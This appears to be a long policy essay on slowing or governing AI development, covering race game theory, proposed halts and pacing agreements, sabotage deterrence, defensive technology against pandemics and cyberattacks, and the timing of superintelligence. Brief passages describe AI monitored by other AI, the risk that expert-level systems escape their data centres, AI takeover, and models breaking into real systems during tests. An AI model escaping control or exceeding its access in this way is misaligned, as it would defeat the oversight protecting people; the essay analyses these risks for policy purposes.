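He imagines two rival countries, one of them yours. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if your rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the world order that follows is somewhere between the one you want and the one your rival wants.

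We can model this as a game in which your country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, and the compromise at 0.75. If both countries rush, we assume each is equally likely to win. Your country's expected values are then as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35 |

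Each side does better to rush if its rival rushes and to hold back if its rival holds back, even without a treaty or threat of punishment. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. With these values, holding back is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is more than 46% likely to hold back too. Carlsmith warns that prophecies can be self-fulfilling, since a government that keeps saying its rivals are bound to race gives them a reason to race.

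The result depends on the values. If the compromise is halfway between the two countries' preferences, restraint is no longer a country's best reply to restraint when it values a world led by its rival at less than about 11% of a world it leads itself. Beliefs about the danger matter at least as much. If a government thinks the three risks are 5%, 6% and 2% instead of 50%, 60% and 10%, the game in the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. A leader who thinks there is no danger might not want a joint slowdown at all.

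In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can develop AI at any speed from zero to full, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company that advances at full speed raises its profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

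If both companies advance only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and they run no risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face a hazard rate λ. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to their growth, and they can sustain joint pacing only if λ is at least that large. A company whose rival always races gives up more growth by slowing down, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival doesn't slow in return. Racing stops being stable only when λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α.

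Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. The two thresholds are then 5% and 10% a year. Below 5%, companies that start level with each other and with safety cannot sustain pacing. Between 5% and 10%, they could settle into either racing or pacing, as in a stag hunt. Above 10%, pacing is still stable but always racing is not.

These thresholds are high, since a hazard of 5% a year means a 39% chance of disaster within a decade. The companies tolerate this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else. The thresholds would also fall, to 2% and 4%, if safety research sped up to 80% of full speed, because pacing would then slow growth less.

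Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company can race with an unreleased model and build a lead before its rival notices. In the example above, with future profits discounted at 15% a year, companies facing a 7% hazard could sustain pacing even if they learned of each other's progress nearly five years late. If the hazard were 5.5%, they would have to learn of that progress within about a year. Companies that want to pace therefore have a reason to let outside evaluators examine their unreleased models. The model behind these figures leaves out a lot, including disagreement about the size of the hazard, which may be the main obstacle in practice.

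### A verified halt

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence until it can go ahead safely, which might take decades. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provides the full text of an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. People could keep using today's AI.

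The draft would limit the number of elementary calculations used to train a model, because models trained with more calculations are generally more capable. Nobody could use more than 10^24. Anyone using between 10^22 and 10^24 would need permission, and inspectors would monitor the training. Some existing models exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations.

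Governments would enforce the limits by gathering the world's AI chips in monitored facilities. They would find the chips through sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each H100 does 5 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, such a cluster would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the upper one.

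A limit on the number of calculations used to train a model gets weaker as researchers find more efficient methods. If methods became six times more efficient each year, a model trained with 10^24 calculations two years from now would be as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^25 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or helps people evade the agreement. Such a ban is much more intrusive than counting chips because it restricts what scientists can study.

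The strongest argument against a halt is that it might not last. The AI Futures Project warns that chips could pile up unused during a long international slowdown, so that AI would advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. A halt that failed after fifteen years could lead to a faster and more dangerous race than the one it stopped. Enforcement is also risky. In a 2025 talk, Scher considered sanctions and the destruction of a violator's infrastructure, and acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

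Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up valuable AI and America's lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would create some openings for authoritarian rule. They think it is worth pursuing, even though they admit the political will doesn't exist, because even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than people accept from any other industry. But that argument supports a halt only if the halt lasts long enough for safety research to succeed.

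### Negotiated slowing

In 2026 several groups proposed slowing AI instead of stopping it. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

The most detailed plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out the same month. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people must avoid the risks to enjoy the growth.

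Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how it would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies then resume training under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is about as capable as the greatest human experts. They put these systems to work on making superintelligence safe, keeping them in secure data centres where other AI systems watch everything they do.

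Companies also have to publish their algorithms, so that rivals, academics and the public can spot dangerous work. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the evaluation group METR, says this would be very hard to achieve, because it would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead. Each side also builds its data centres so that the other could destroy them if the deal broke down, an arrangement the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction.

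Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan solves the wrong problem, because inspectors can check whether a country is keeping an agreement but can't give it a reason to sign one. The plan attracts China by sharing American algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. An agreement that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. The United States and the Soviet Union had much the same difficulty with the Baruch Plan.

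*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the related problem that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a new training method that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents shout and threaten until they agree. Governments would probably want a better procedure before making their data centres easy to destroy. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better idea, and thought even an improvised arrangement would be better than an uncontrolled race.

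According to Friedman, even Plan A's planners give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, depending on the author. They put the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Together, these estimates imply a 2% to 8% chance that the agreement both starts and lasts a decade without serious impairment.

A government could start by regulating companies in its own country. In August the AI Futures Project published four options for the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder rule would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the safety research, so they would gain little from passing off other work as safety research.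 Another option would let companies use AI to speed up their own research only if that AI finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth is the limit on each company's monthly existential risk.

The usual objection to a domestic slowdown is that China would win. The group estimates that American companies are 4 to 8 months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. A slowdown could therefore gain about a year at most, unless China slowed down too. It might protect the American lead if companies used the time to improve security, since a foreign government could easily steal their best models today.

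In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing AI development in an essay titled *We must pace the frontier*. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, while critics warned that government intervention might mostly protect established companies from competition. The critics have a point, because rules that stop companies from advancing the frontier also keep the current leaders ahead, but such rules can still reduce the danger.

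### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rivals might restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argue that no great power would stand by while another gained control of superintelligence, or lost control of it. That power would first try to disable the rival project, perhaps through spies or cyberattacks, and might bomb the data centres if those failed. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

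Deterrence of this kind doesn't require trust, and data centres are large, fragile targets. The main problem is knowing when to attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, but nothing comparable would reveal that a rival was about to build a superintelligence. A comment on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this point about Plan A's version of the threat. It is as if governments had to rely on experts who disagreed with each other to tell them whether a nuclear attack had begun.

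Even a good spy agency could prompt many mistaken attacks. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each year of being close to superintelligence, and the agency raises the alarm in 90% of the years when this is true and 10% of the years when it isn't. Only about a third of its alarms would then be correct. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack projects that posed no immediate danger, and its victims might retaliate with conventional or even nuclear weapons.

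Vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse in other ways. Friedman notes that a country expecting to lose its data centres would be tempted to strike first. A country whose economy relied less on AI might also destroy everyone's data centres just to weaken its rival. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because submarines can survive an attack and retaliate, so there is less to gain by striking first.

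Even if a threat worked, both sides would still need to make superintelligence safe or agree never to build it, and meanwhile new methods would make dangerous projects easier to hide. Deterrence therefore works better as support for an agreement than as a replacement for one.

### A lead for the democracies

Amodei had earlier proposed a very different route. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear lead in powerful AI by developing it quickly, protecting its supply chain and denying rivals advanced chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually, even its strongest adversaries might decide they would be better off joining.

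This makes some sense if rivals will rush whatever anyone else does. In Carlsmith's example, it is better for your own country to build the technology before its rival does. A front-runner with a large lead could also slow down to do safety work, using up its advantage without falling behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead".

The physicist Max Tegmark criticized the strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that developers were much closer to building superhuman AI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race would lose control of its AI, and it would make no difference which country that was. He wanted the United States and China each to impose binding safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to do the same. Under his proposal, companies could still build AI for particular purposes, such as discovering drugs,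 and people would get many of the benefits.

Tegmark's criticism is decisive if control is very unlikely to be ready in time. If the odds are closer to even, as in Carlsmith's example, a lead has some value, but 4 to 8 months leaves little time for safety work. Pursuing a longer lead means going faster, which uses up some of the time the lead was supposed to provide. It also makes cooperation less likely, because a rival that hears a coalition announce a plan to dominate it has little reason to expect restraint. In a stag hunt, expecting the other side to race may be enough to start the race.

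Amodei's call two years later for pacing doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier view, since a country with a lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. But the coalition would have to choose to let its lead shrink when the military and commercial rewards for pressing on were greatest.

### Cheating

All limits on AI depend on finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had 20 million chips like the H100, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000 chips, which together could do 10^24 calculations in under two hours. They would use several hundred megawatts of electricity, so a cheating government would probably have to spread them over many sites, making it harder to run them together. The planners think a hidden Chinese project of this size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.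 That estimate could be badly wrong if someone found a much more efficient way to build AI.

Plan A would make companies publish their research, while the MIRI draft would ban the dangerous kinds of research. In a LessWrong discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader argued that free publication had driven most progress in AI and would probably lead someone to an algorithm that could run a superintelligence on modest hardware. He would rather have researchers work under security clearances, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough and could secretly use it. Kokotajlo added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

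Neither side has a good plan for what to do if someone finds a very efficient algorithm. Anyone might use it if it is public, and even if it is kept secret, the two governments best able to cheat will have it. Limits on chips are therefore most useful if progress continues to need enormous amounts of computing power.

### Power

More effective limits take more power to enforce. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council governing the agreement. Carlsmith, who supports building the capacity to restrain AI, worries most that international limits would concentrate power and give up ground to authoritarian governments. He expects fewer problems from national regulation, because national governments already regulate dangerous industries.

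Plan A also needs fewer watchers than Bostrom's surveillance state, but they might see nearly as much. If people rely on AI for business, politics and personal advice, a government that can monitor every AI data centre can monitor most of what they do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan guarantees a service that keeps no records of users' requests, but only on 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power, one millionth of the planned total of about 100 billion. A further 100 million H100s' worth would have partial protection.

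The author who replied said the group would accept much wider privacy protection. He also argued that the surveillance would be worse without Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. But another reader pointed out that governments able to carry out Plan A could just as easily do so without the privacy rules. The rules would protect people only if courts, voters or other governments could punish officials for breaking them.

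### Lost benefits

How much benefit a limit gives up depends mostly on where it is set. The MIRI draft would keep AI near its present level, perhaps for decades, and give up whatever cures and inventions more capable systems would have produced. Plan A allows AI as capable as the best human experts, which in Astral Codex Ten's scenario is enough to cure cancer by 2035 and make everyone rich. If so, most of the benefits come before superintelligence, and a pause at that point would give up little. But it would also be more dangerous than a pause near the present level, since billions of systems that capable might escape their data centres.

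Some preparations would be useful under any of these plans and cost little. Friedman, despite his doubts about Plan A, favours crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular catastrophic abilities, limited inspections and research on verification. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government try a rule reserving 5% to 20% of computing power for safety research, and arrange in advance for auditors to work inside the companies. Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". It would let governments slow AI development quickly if evidence of danger grew, without committing them to a slowdown now.

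## Could defences make the world safe without such limits?

Limits on AI are meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who might misuse them. Another approach is to assume that such abilities will spread, and to try to have vaccines, clean air and secure software in place before they do.

### Protective technology first

Bostrom set out this idea, which he called differential technological development, in a 2002 paper on existential risk. He doubted that anyone could permanently block a technology that was feasible and profitable, but thought people could influence which of two technologies came first. In biology, he wanted faster progress on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and slower progress on anything that would help people make biological weapons. His 2019 wording, quoted in Wen (2024), *Differential technology development*, also covers technologies that reduce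 existential risks from nature.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 15, with a hazard rate of 2% a year in between. The chance of catastrophe during those five years is 9.5%. Developing the defence five years sooner or delaying the dangerous technology by five years would remove that risk. But extra money for the whole field might bring both forward equally, leaving the world exposed for just as long.

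Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, start from climate policy, where governments have promoted low-emission technologies to replace dirtier ones. Their forum post, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, distinguishes defensive technologies such as vaccines, which reduce a danger without changing its source, from substitutes, which provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does compared with coal. A third option is to make the dangerous technology safer, for instance with DNA printers that won't make smallpox.

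All this requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to have some influence over when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. It is hardest when the same invention helps both attackers and defenders, as with an AI that finds flaws in software. It then matters which side gets to use the invention first.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the idea into a political programme in 2023. In *d/acc* (2025), he describes it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He is enthusiastic about most technology but worries that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

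Buterin argues that safety need not require central control. He thinks people can protect themselves without a powerful ruler where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, but need a strong state where attack is easy. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, he sees safety and decentralisation as linked because a decentralised society also discourages attacks. If he is right, better defences could spare the world the global surveillance that Bostrom thought it might need.

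This argument is persuasive for defences like air filters, which work without anyone identifying the attacker. But an airport that cleans its air mostly protects people who will spend the next week somewhere else, so it has too little reason to pay for the filters. Defence therefore still needs a good deal of public money, even if it may need less central control than limits do.

According to Coinlive, Buterin proposes, as well as defences, making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm and building a global "soft pause" into computer hardware. The pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Such a pause would itself be a form of central control, though much narrower than watching everybody.

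### Four layers against an engineered virus

Suppose someone releases an engineered virus in a busy airport, and each infected person infects three others five days later. Unchecked, the virus would reach most of the world about ten weeks after the point when a thousand people have just caught it.

The first layer is early detection. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, which can reveal a virus nobody was looking for. This lets the response start sooner, especially if people spread the virus for weeks before they feel ill, though detection alone doesn't stop any infections. The manufacturer Illumina has advertised a price of $2 per billion letters of DNA for its largest machines. At that price, reading 300 billion letters per sample costs $600, and sampling 100 places every day would cost about $22 million a year, plus staff and transport. The American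 government began testing volunteers at airports in 2021 and later added wastewater from aircraft, and the non-profit SecureBio sequences sewage from several American cities. These programmes sample only a small share of travellers and residents.

Clean indoor air slows the spread of an airborne virus through shared rooms, even when nobody knows who is infected or what the virus is. Ventilation and filters help, as do far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills airborne microbes but barely penetrates skin. In a 2022 experiment by Ewan Eadie and colleagues, such lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by over 98%. Ten million lamps at $500 each would cost $5 billion before installation. Companies already sell the lamps, but few buildings have any. In 2023, American engineers published a standard for infection control in buildings, but it is voluntary unless a government adopts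 it.

Protective equipment is for people who cannot stay at home, such as those who run hospitals, power stations and food supplies. A reusable rubber respirator costs about $40, so equipping 50 million workers would cost about $2 billion. Factories already make these respirators, but governments are bad at keeping reserves. In March 2020 the American stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials expected to need in a year of severe pandemic, partly because nobody had replaced most of those used in 2009.

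Vaccines come last, because scientists have to identify the virus before they can design a vaccine against it. British regulators authorised the first widely used Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to cut this to 100 days and sought $3.5 billion for its work from 2022 to 2026. But in August 2025 the United States cancelled about $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to design.

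No layer has to be perfect. If clean air halves the spread, each person infects 1.5 others, and about 10 million people catch the virus in the 100 days before a vaccine is ready. If respirators halve it again, each person infects only 0.75 others, and the outbreak dies out after about 4,000 infections. Both halvings are assumptions and would be hard to achieve, because people also infect each other at home. An attacker could also release several viruses at once. But all four layers would cost very little compared with the trillions of dollars lost to Covid-19. They exist in some form in 2026, though no country has them ready on the scale this example requires.

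### The adaptation buffer

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available to build such defences an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can see from the most advanced AI what bad actors will soon be able to do, and ends when AI with that ability is widely available.

The buffer ends because the cost of matching an older model falls quickly, even as the best models cost more and more to train. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner therefore thinks trying to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, would become more invasive and less effective over time.

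Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, usually trail the closed models that companies keep on their own computers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports an October 2026 finding by the research group Epoch AI. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had reported a gap of 4 to 7 months using earlier open models and AISI's own tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

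The real buffer could be shorter, because criminals also buy illegal access to closed models, or longer, because attackers take time to learn new tools. Either way, it is short compared with the time most organisations take to change. A hospital that replaces its equipment every five years would replace only about a tenth of it in six and a half months.

Defenders can still do a lot in that time if they get the best models first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model before general release. Five months later, as GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that these organisations had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Its authors work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Mozilla, one of the organisations,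 gives a similar account. It fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

But after finding a flaw, defenders must also get the repair to users. Firefox's programmers publish their repairs before users receive the update, and a repair shows an attacker where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

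The buffer for biology may already be over. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had just warned that its models were close to being able to do this. In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI found that an earlier open model, GLM-5.2, was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set. Software companies used their buffer to fix thousands of flaws, but nothing comparable has happened with clean air, masks or vaccines.

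### How well are defences holding?

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its officials said that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" they had seen (Johnson 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and more cheaply. Their tools were easy to detect, but the agency warned that future ones might be stealthier (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

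This is good evidence that defence can work, but also that people often neglect it. The weaknesses were familiar and fixes were available, but the attacks still caused outages and let intruders into systems. The finding also covers only attacks the NCSC knew about, which probably leaves out the stealthiest.

A week later AISI reported a harder test, on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router made the task easier than intended. The NCSC warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected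 organisation. But it also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It advised organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. If open models stay 6 to 7 months behind, anyone could have these abilities by about the middle of 2027.

AI could defend networks too, but David Chismon of the NCSC thinks it currently helps attackers more. An attacking program can detect whether it has broken in, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defensive program works on systems that people are using, where a bad repair could shut down the business it was meant to protect. Its success is also harder to recognise. Somebody therefore has to check each action (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

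### How the balance shifts with investment

The balance of offence and defence is, roughly, how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount spent on defence. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that this balance, often treated as a fixed property of a technology, can change as both sides invest more, and that in some cases rising investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, an invader can find an unguarded stretch of border when two countries have only a few soldiers each, but not once both have enough to cover the whole border.

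They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share *p* of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. On average there are

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

of these. That is 9 when each side finds 10% of the flaws, 25 when each finds half, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that.

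Mozilla's optimism makes sense if Firefox is past the halfway point, but hospitals with old software may not have reached it, and their risk may still be rising. The model assumes that repairs are immediate and new code adds no flaws, which makes defenders look safer than they are. On the other hand, two sides using similar AI would tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the model, even when each side finds 99% of the flaws, the attacker has a 63% chance of knowing at least one that the defender missed.

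### When defence is not enough

Attack may be inherently cheaper than defence. For example, nobody has found an affordable way to protect a city from a large nuclear attack. This doesn't always matter, because a government can outspend a small group of terrorists a thousand times over, and economic growth could make that easier. But defence fails when even a rich society cannot afford it, or when the attacker is another rich society.

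Defences may also reach only some of the people who need them. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with about three in four in high-income countries. A virus that keeps spreading in unprotected countries can evolve and return to protected ones. The NCSC sees a similar gap widening between organisations that defend themselves with AI and those with weak security, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

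An attack with a pathogen that could kill everyone has to succeed only once to destroy society, whereas society can recover from a stolen database. If a defence stops 99.9% of attempts and there are 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. This is a reason to prefer defences that also limit the damage after an attack succeeds. Clean air, for instance, still slows the spread of a virus after someone has released it.

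The most serious gap in Toner's argument is that, as she says, it does not cover AI takeover. An adaptation buffer exists because responsible people have the most capable AI before malicious people do. If that AI is itself the threat, the danger arrives with it and there may be no buffer. Defenders might also be relying on the same system for protection. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as using exposed passwords. Ordinary security could therefore have stopped many of them, but that would be much less reassuring with a superintelligence.

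Several of these problems could also arrive together. Toner doesn't like humanity's chances if AI brings several new threats, economic disruption and a possible loss of control within a few years.

### Using defences and limits together

Supporters of defence have good reason to worry about the burden of limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention notes that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. But a limit needed only until defences are ready is much less demanding than a permanent one. If a defence takes 18 months to install and the buffer is six and a half months, delaying the release of open models by a year would close the gap.

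*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a "crucial complement" to changing what AI systems can do. Toner also favours short delays, and better forecasts so people can prepare sooner. She sees more promise in limits for the dangers that her buffer does not cover. Export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they could reduce the number of companies and countries able to build the huge computing clusters that train the most advanced models.

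## Is it safer to develop the technology faster or slower?

Waiting gives people time to make a dangerous technology safer, but it prolongs the dangers the technology might have ended. The best time to go ahead depends on how quickly safety improves and what people lose by waiting.

### A simple timing model

Suppose humanity will launch a technology such as superintelligence once, and the launch has a probability *P* of ending in catastrophe. Safety work reduces *P* at a rate *g* a year, so after *t* years it has fallen from its starting value *P*₀ to *P*₀e^(−*gt*). Until the launch, people also face a background hazard of *m* a year from everything else, which a successful launch would end. Their chance of surviving both dangers is

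e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*).

Each year of waiting adds about *gP* to the chance of a successful launch, while the background hazard takes away about *m*(1 − *P*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first amount is larger. The two are equal, and survival is most likely, when

*P* = *m*/(*m* + *g*).

If *P* is already below that level, the best time to launch is now. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Damon Binder published a model of this kind in 2021.

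If the starting risk is 20%, safety progress is 10% a year and the background existential hazard is 0.1% a year, the launch should wait about 30 years, until *P* has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. This background hazard is slightly higher than Ord's estimates imply for all dangers other than AI. Waiting 30 years gives humanity a 96% chance of survival, compared with 80% if it launches immediately and 94% if it waits 60 years, so waiting too long does much less harm than launching too soon.

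Now let *m* be the ordinary death rate of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, which Bostrom models as a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. If a successful launch would end disease and ageing, they do best if the launch happens when *P* is 0.025/0.125, or 20%. The risk is already at that level, so they should not wait.

### Whose losses count

The two calculations assume the same technology but differ in what they count. The first counts only events that would end humanity, so a death from cancer during the 30-year wait doesn't affect it. The second counts the deaths of people now alive but gives no weight to anyone born later. Under the second, extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, most of whom would die within several decades anyway.

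The second calculation also exaggerates how soon people will die. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people are young enough to have decades left, but the calculation assumes a constant 2.5% risk of death a year, which would kill many of them early. At 0.8% a year, the best wait is about ten years, or slightly less because today's population will die faster as it ages. Counting only existing people still shortens the wait a great deal, but the conclusion that they should not wait at all comes partly from this simplification.

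### Can growth buy safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the speed of technological development as a whole. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, the risk of crossing a dangerous stretch is the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, so crossing it twice as fast halves the risk. Stopping permanently at any level with some risk makes catastrophe eventually certain. Even returning to the safer technology of 1924 would not help much if people then had to live through the next century's nuclear standoffs again.

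Faster development helps only if safer conditions lie ahead, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think growing wealth could create them. In their main model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, but their survival is worth at least as much as before. With their central value for how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, giving up 1% of consumption reduces welfare only about a third as much in a society ten times as rich.

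The hazard rate in this model is proportional to

*A*^α × *x*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of potential output that people consume, and β is larger than α. In the example simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology would double the hazard if people consumed everything they could. But if they kept their consumption at its old level and spent the rest on safety, *x* would halve and the hazard would fall by half.

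A planner in a poor society spends nothing on safety, so the hazard rises with technology. Once the society is rich enough, safety spending grows and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern in which inequality or pollution first rises with economic growth and then falls. The curve gives an economic reason to believe in a time of perils. Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model for treating consumption as the source of danger, and this version treats technology as the source instead.

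In the simulation, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then falls, leaving a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. An added 1.1% chance of catastrophe from rushing would cancel that benefit.

### When speed adds to the danger

The argument for speed holds only if safety accelerates along with technology. Suppose the hazard is an index of dangerous technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where the divisor represents laws and institutions that improve independently of the technology. If the index grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is finite and humanity might survive. If it grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Speeding up AI development but not lawmaking would likewise make the index grow faster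 without changing the divisor.

Step risk also weakens the case for faster development. If an experiment's risk is fixed, running it sooner doesn't change that risk, but running many experiments at once could make each more dangerous, for instance because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. The newer version of the paper, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, concludes that this can limit the safest growth rate, though the rate remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add in its abstract that this rate "may easily be high".

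This result rules out stopping forever, but it cannot show whether AI companies are now moving too fast, because the safest speed could still be well below the present one. It therefore doesn't support the general argument against slowing down that 2PM, a business publication, draws from it.

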